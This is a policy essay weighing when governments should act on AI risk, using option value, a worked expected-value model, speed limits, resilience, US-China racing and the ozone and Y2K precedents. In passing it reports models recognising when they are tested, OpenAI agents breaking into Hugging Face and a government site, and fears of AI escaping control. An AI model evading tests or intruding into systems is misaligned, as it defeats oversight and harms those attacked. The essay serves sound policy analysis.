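In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when any major technology is new, people could change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from unpaved roads. The commission could not have foreseen suburbs that people can't live in without a car.

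Leaded petrol shows how long a late correction can take. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Some doctors warned about the lead from the start, so ignorance was only part of the problem. The industry also had a profitable product and demanded proof of harm.

Collingridge thought governments should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than always acting early or always waiting. He also thought they should avoid depending heavily on a technology before they understand it. This advice is hard to apply to AI. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so correcting course is already expensive, while the evidence is still incomplete and experts disagree about the danger.

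### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the alternative open is worth something in itself. For example, waiting a year to build a dam still leaves the option of building it, but flooding the valley is permanent. *Metis AI* (2026) explains that ordinary comparisons of expected costs and benefits tend to undervalue keeping options open because they treat the decision as happening only once.

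Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Someone who fears superintelligence sees building it as irreversible, like flooding the valley. Someone who fears regulation might see a law the same way, since researchers who move abroad may never return and governments rarely close agencies. Option value favours whichever course is easier to reverse. A reporting rule that expires after two years is easy to reverse, while a worldwide ban that involved destroying chip factories would be hard to reverse.

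How fast people learn also matters. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows this for climate policy. A planner has to decide what share of emissions to cut without knowing how strongly the climate responds to them. Call the share *μ* and the strength of the response *s*, and suppose the total cost is

2.5*μ*² + *s*(1 − *μ*)

where the first part is the cost of cutting emissions and the second is the damage from the rest. In this invented case, *s* is equally likely to be 2 or 4. If the planner acts now on the average of 3, the best choice is to cut 60%, at an expected cost of 2.1. If the planner waits and learns the true value, the best choice is 40% or 80%, and the average cost is 2.0. Waiting therefore saves 0.1, unless the emissions released in the meantime do permanent damage worth more than that. The exercise's general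 lesson is that waiting can be better when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better when they learn slowly and may soon cross a tipping point.

Companies deciding whether to adopt AI face a smaller version of this choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three options for a company: using today's AI throughout the business, running a limited trial, or waiting. A trial costs money, but the company learns how AI works in its own offices and can decide later whether to expand its use. A company that waits can watch AI improve but doesn't gain that experience. Similarly, a government could hire AI evaluators and require incident reports before it decides whether to restrict anything.

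Waiting preserves an option only if it is still possible to act later and the losses in the meantime are limited. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a 2004 paper by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that sets out similar conditions for business investments. A company that waits to buy software can usually meet these conditions, but a government that waits to act on a catastrophic risk may not, because the loss could be enormous and leave nobody able to respond.

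### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on getting a warning. Suppose a danger has a 0.1 chance of being real, and would cost 100 if it is. Acting now costs 2 whether or not the danger is real, and would halve the loss. The expected gain is

0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3

A government that waits pays the 2 only if a warning comes in time. Let *q* be the chance of a timely warning if the danger is real. Because the government starts late, it then averts only 40% of the loss. The expected gain from waiting is

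0.1 × *q* × (40 − 2) = 3.8*q*

Waiting is better only if 3.8*q* is more than 3, so *q* must be above about 0.79. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting | Waiting wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3.8*q* | 0.79 |
| The chance that the danger is real is 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.9*q* | 0.26 |
| The chance that the danger is real is 0.2 | 8 | 7.6*q* | Never |
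| Action costs 4, whether early or late | 1 | 3.6*q* | 0.28 |
| Early action averts only 30%, because it is badly aimed | 1 | 3.8*q* | 0.26 |
| Late action averts 60%, because it is better aimed | 3 | 5.8*q* | 0.52 |
| Late action averts only 20% | 3 | 1.8*q* | Never |
| The loss would be 1,000 | 48 | 39.8*q* | Never |

With the other numbers unchanged, acting now isn't worthwhile if the danger has less than a 4% chance of being real. If the chance is above about 17%, acting now is better even when a warning is certain. The forecasting panel's median estimates fall on either side of 4%, at 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with fast progress. So two people could agree about everything else in the model and still disagree about whether to act because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

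The model also leaves out a lot, including false alarms. If warnings appear in one of every five cases where the danger isn't real, the average cost of waiting rises by 0.36, and *q* has to be above 0.88 for waiting to be better. The cost of 2 is supposed to include lost benefits, but those could be much larger than 2. The model treats extinction as just another large cost, and assumes that the government can't do a little now and more later.

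Most importantly, it omits that early action can make a warning more likely. Suppose *q* is 0.5, so that waiting is worth 1.9 and acting now is worth 3. If a law requiring tests and incident reports raised *q* to 0.9 but reduced the payoff by 0.2, waiting with the law in place would be worth 3.42 − 0.2 = 3.22, slightly more than acting now. People who want to wait for evidence therefore have a strong reason to support rules that produce it.

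Nobody knows *q* for advanced AI, but there are reasons to doubt that it is close to 1. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. News of an incident can also come months late, as it did with the attempted break-in at a government site. A warning also has to lead to action. The break-in at Hugging Face was about as clear a warning as possible without victims, but Congress had not passed a law in response by early December.

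### The evidence dilemma and triggers

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report describes the evidence but doesn't recommend policies.

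The report itself shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It came out in February 2026 and used research published before December 2025. It estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. By May, METR's estimate for the best model was more than three hours. By September, Amodei was warning that AI agents could soon take over the internet. He may be wrong, but a policymaker who relied on the February report would have had no reason to expect such a warning that year.

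One way to resolve the dilemma is to agree now on what to do if certain evidence appears. In an "if-then" commitment, an AI company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises specific safeguards if a model has it. People who doubt the danger can accept such a rule because they expect it never to apply. It also gives people who fear the danger a decision made before the company has a finished product it wants to sell.

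Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some took precautions when they approached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had decided beforehand that serious doubt was enough reason to add safeguards, which avoids some of the delay of waiting for proof. Berkowitz reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

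These commitments have two main weaknesses. They depend on tests that a capable model might recognise as tests, and most are voluntary, so a company can change its threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its promises to pause unilaterally in February 2026. A law could stop companies from doing this, but legislators would have to choose thresholds that still made sense several years later. They could instead require companies to set and publish thresholds and let a regulator update them, which is quicker than passing a new law each time.

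### Speed limits

Instead of setting a threshold, a government could limit how fast AI develops. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's mathematical model of such limits, people learn about a technology both by using it more and by waiting. More use may cause irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The company developing the technology may know more about it than the regulator does, but the company cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success.

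Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an "adaptive speed limit" works well here. The regulator caps how far the company can go in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns more. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so it will usually go up to the cap. If it stays below the cap, it is being cautious even by its own standards, perhaps because it has seen something worrying, and its caution can only help society. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by steering the technology directly. It also has no reason to abandon the policy later, so companies can believe it will last.

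The result assumes that the regulator can measure the technology and enforce the cap. The model also includes only one company, with no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it.

Amodei's November proposal is a cruder way to slow AI that improves itself. It would legally require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, though the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

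Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of 14 days hopelessly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

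The total delay depends on how many generations of models it applies to. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, six more generations once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra "year or two" he said could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with older models while they waited. Still, the proposed law would be much stronger than Anthropic's own experiment.

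### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about the speed of AI development, because they expect AI to change society more slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion can take decades. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little from them until the 1920s, after they had rearranged their buildings and work. If AI spreads at a similar speed, people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

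Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated this view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think people and organisations will determine the pace of change. They disagree with AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and point out that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption when they treat slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They want to know, for instance, how to make clinical trials faster without making them less safe, because AI may discover drugs faster than hospitals can test them.

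They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand attacks and accidents. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk. Bengio and colleagues' examples include strengthening critical infrastructure and developing tools that detect AI-generated content. Another example is the move to new cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic urged in December. In the worked example, a measure like this reduces the loss whether or not there is a warning, and it also protects against human hackers.

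The part of the argument about slow diffusion is weaker for some dangers than for others. It applies well to job losses, because an employer has to reorganise work before AI can replace many people. But OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and that didn't depend on anyone adopting them first. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that AI can't yet do open-ended research by itself. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, which matters because a single result could soon be out of date.

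Slowing AI development and building resilience can support each other. After the break-in, Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That time would help only if companies and governments used it to strengthen their defenses.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an Institute for Progress paper by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures meant to be worth taking whether or not AI research speeds up dramatically. One is for American and Chinese officials to prepare ways to check that both sides are keeping an agreement on AI, even though no such agreement exists. Preparing costs little and makes an agreement possible later. Another is for Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America, but people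 who think AI is already moving too fast, or who live next to a proposed site, might strongly regret that measure.

### If China doesn't wait

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would carry on. Amodei accepts a version of this objection. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he holds that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow down by more, in his view, the Chinese projects will pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had been avoiding, and perhaps give China military dominance.

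This limit matters for Amodei's own plan. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could slow down by only nine months in total before losing their lead, which is less than the year or two he hopes to gain. To gain the rest, the United States would have to increase its lead or reach an agreement with China. Amodei wants to try both, by keeping advanced chips from China and by negotiating. Anthropic argues that the democracies' lead depends mainly on their greater computing power, so chip controls could allow more time for a slowdown, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate.

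The same reasoning can support acting now. If China is catching up, a country that waits three years before slowing down may have no lead left by then. Negotiations also take years, especially if each side needs a way to verify what the other is doing. A government that thinks it might want an agreement in 2029 should begin talking well before then.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei never shows what a Chinese lead would mean. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and a lead on a test might disappear with the next release. An overwhelming American lead might also be dangerous, because China's leaders might attack Taiwan or American interests if they thought that lead was about to become permanent. This risk weakens the case for seeking safety through a large lead, but it doesn't show that a Chinese lead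 would be harmless.

Some of the disagreement stems from what each country fears most. Suppose the United States and China each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 point each instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios describes AI companies as facing the same one. Now suppose that racing also loses a country 3 points on average, because its own AI might escape control. Racing alone is then worth 2 points and racing together is worth −2, so each country does better by slowing down even if the other doesn't. A government that mainly fears its rival will therefore want to race, but it has a selfish reason to slow down if it mainly fears its own AI.

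Altman seems to think the second danger is real. According to ABC News, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Fortune (2026) reports that experts didn't think any company could credibly slow down alone. But a government can bind all the companies in its territory at once, which many of the companies' employees asked for in July. No authority can do the same for the United States and China, and some experts have suggested a verified agreement like those on nuclear weapons.

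A slowdown by American companies alone might also slow China somewhat. *America First* suggests, while acknowledging that the idea is speculative, that some foreign developers depend on following the public capabilities of American models and would improve more slowly if American companies released new capabilities later. A first test would be to estimate how much of each new Chinese model depends on American ones.

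In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) had urged the two governments to discuss pacing AI development at that month's talks. The Toda Peace Institute argues that democracies can't manage a global danger by coordinating only with each other, and wants the United Nations to start work on verification. That work could take a long time, but a hotline costs little and would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to slow down.

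### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can agree before the science is settled. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, researchers were still arguing about whether CFCs or natural changes in the atmosphere were the cause. Results from research flights into the ozone hole that same month soon pointed strongly to CFCs.

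The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which wouldn't have been enough to save the ozone layer. But it also required regular reviews of the science. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their date forward to 1996. Governments had acted early without having to get the rule right the first time. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

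The negotiators also had to deal with rivals who might not hold back. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't easily profit by refusing to join. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and later received money to help them phase out CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries that agreed to slow down AI could perhaps restrict trade in advanced chips with countries that didn't.

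AI is harder in other respects. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and inspectors could measure production in tonnes. Nobody has an equally good measure of AI progress. The ozone negotiators also had more time, because they signed 13 years after the first scientific warning and the damage built up slowly. Their success supports starting with a limited agreement that governments can strengthen, but it is much weaker evidence on whether governments could agree to halt advanced AI completely.

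### The millennium bug

Early action can also make a danger look imaginary. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars repairing them. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded the danger had been a hoax.

The lack of disasters is what we would expect if the repairs worked, but also if little had needed repair. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain and also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often relied less on computers, and could use software that foreign companies had already repaired.

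Some of the danger from the Y2K bug was real. In 2000 it caused a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Programmers knew exactly what the fault was and when it would take effect, an advantage that AI policymakers don't have.

A government that acts on a 10% danger has to expect the same reaction. In the worked example, acting now is a good decision with an expected gain of 3, but nine times out of ten the danger isn't real and the government has spent 2 for no benefit. Even when the danger is real, half of the loss still happens, and voters may blame the government for that.

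In 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US government spending on natural disasters with presidential election results by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. An elected leader who waits for an AI disaster and then responds generously may therefore do better at the polls than one who prevents it.
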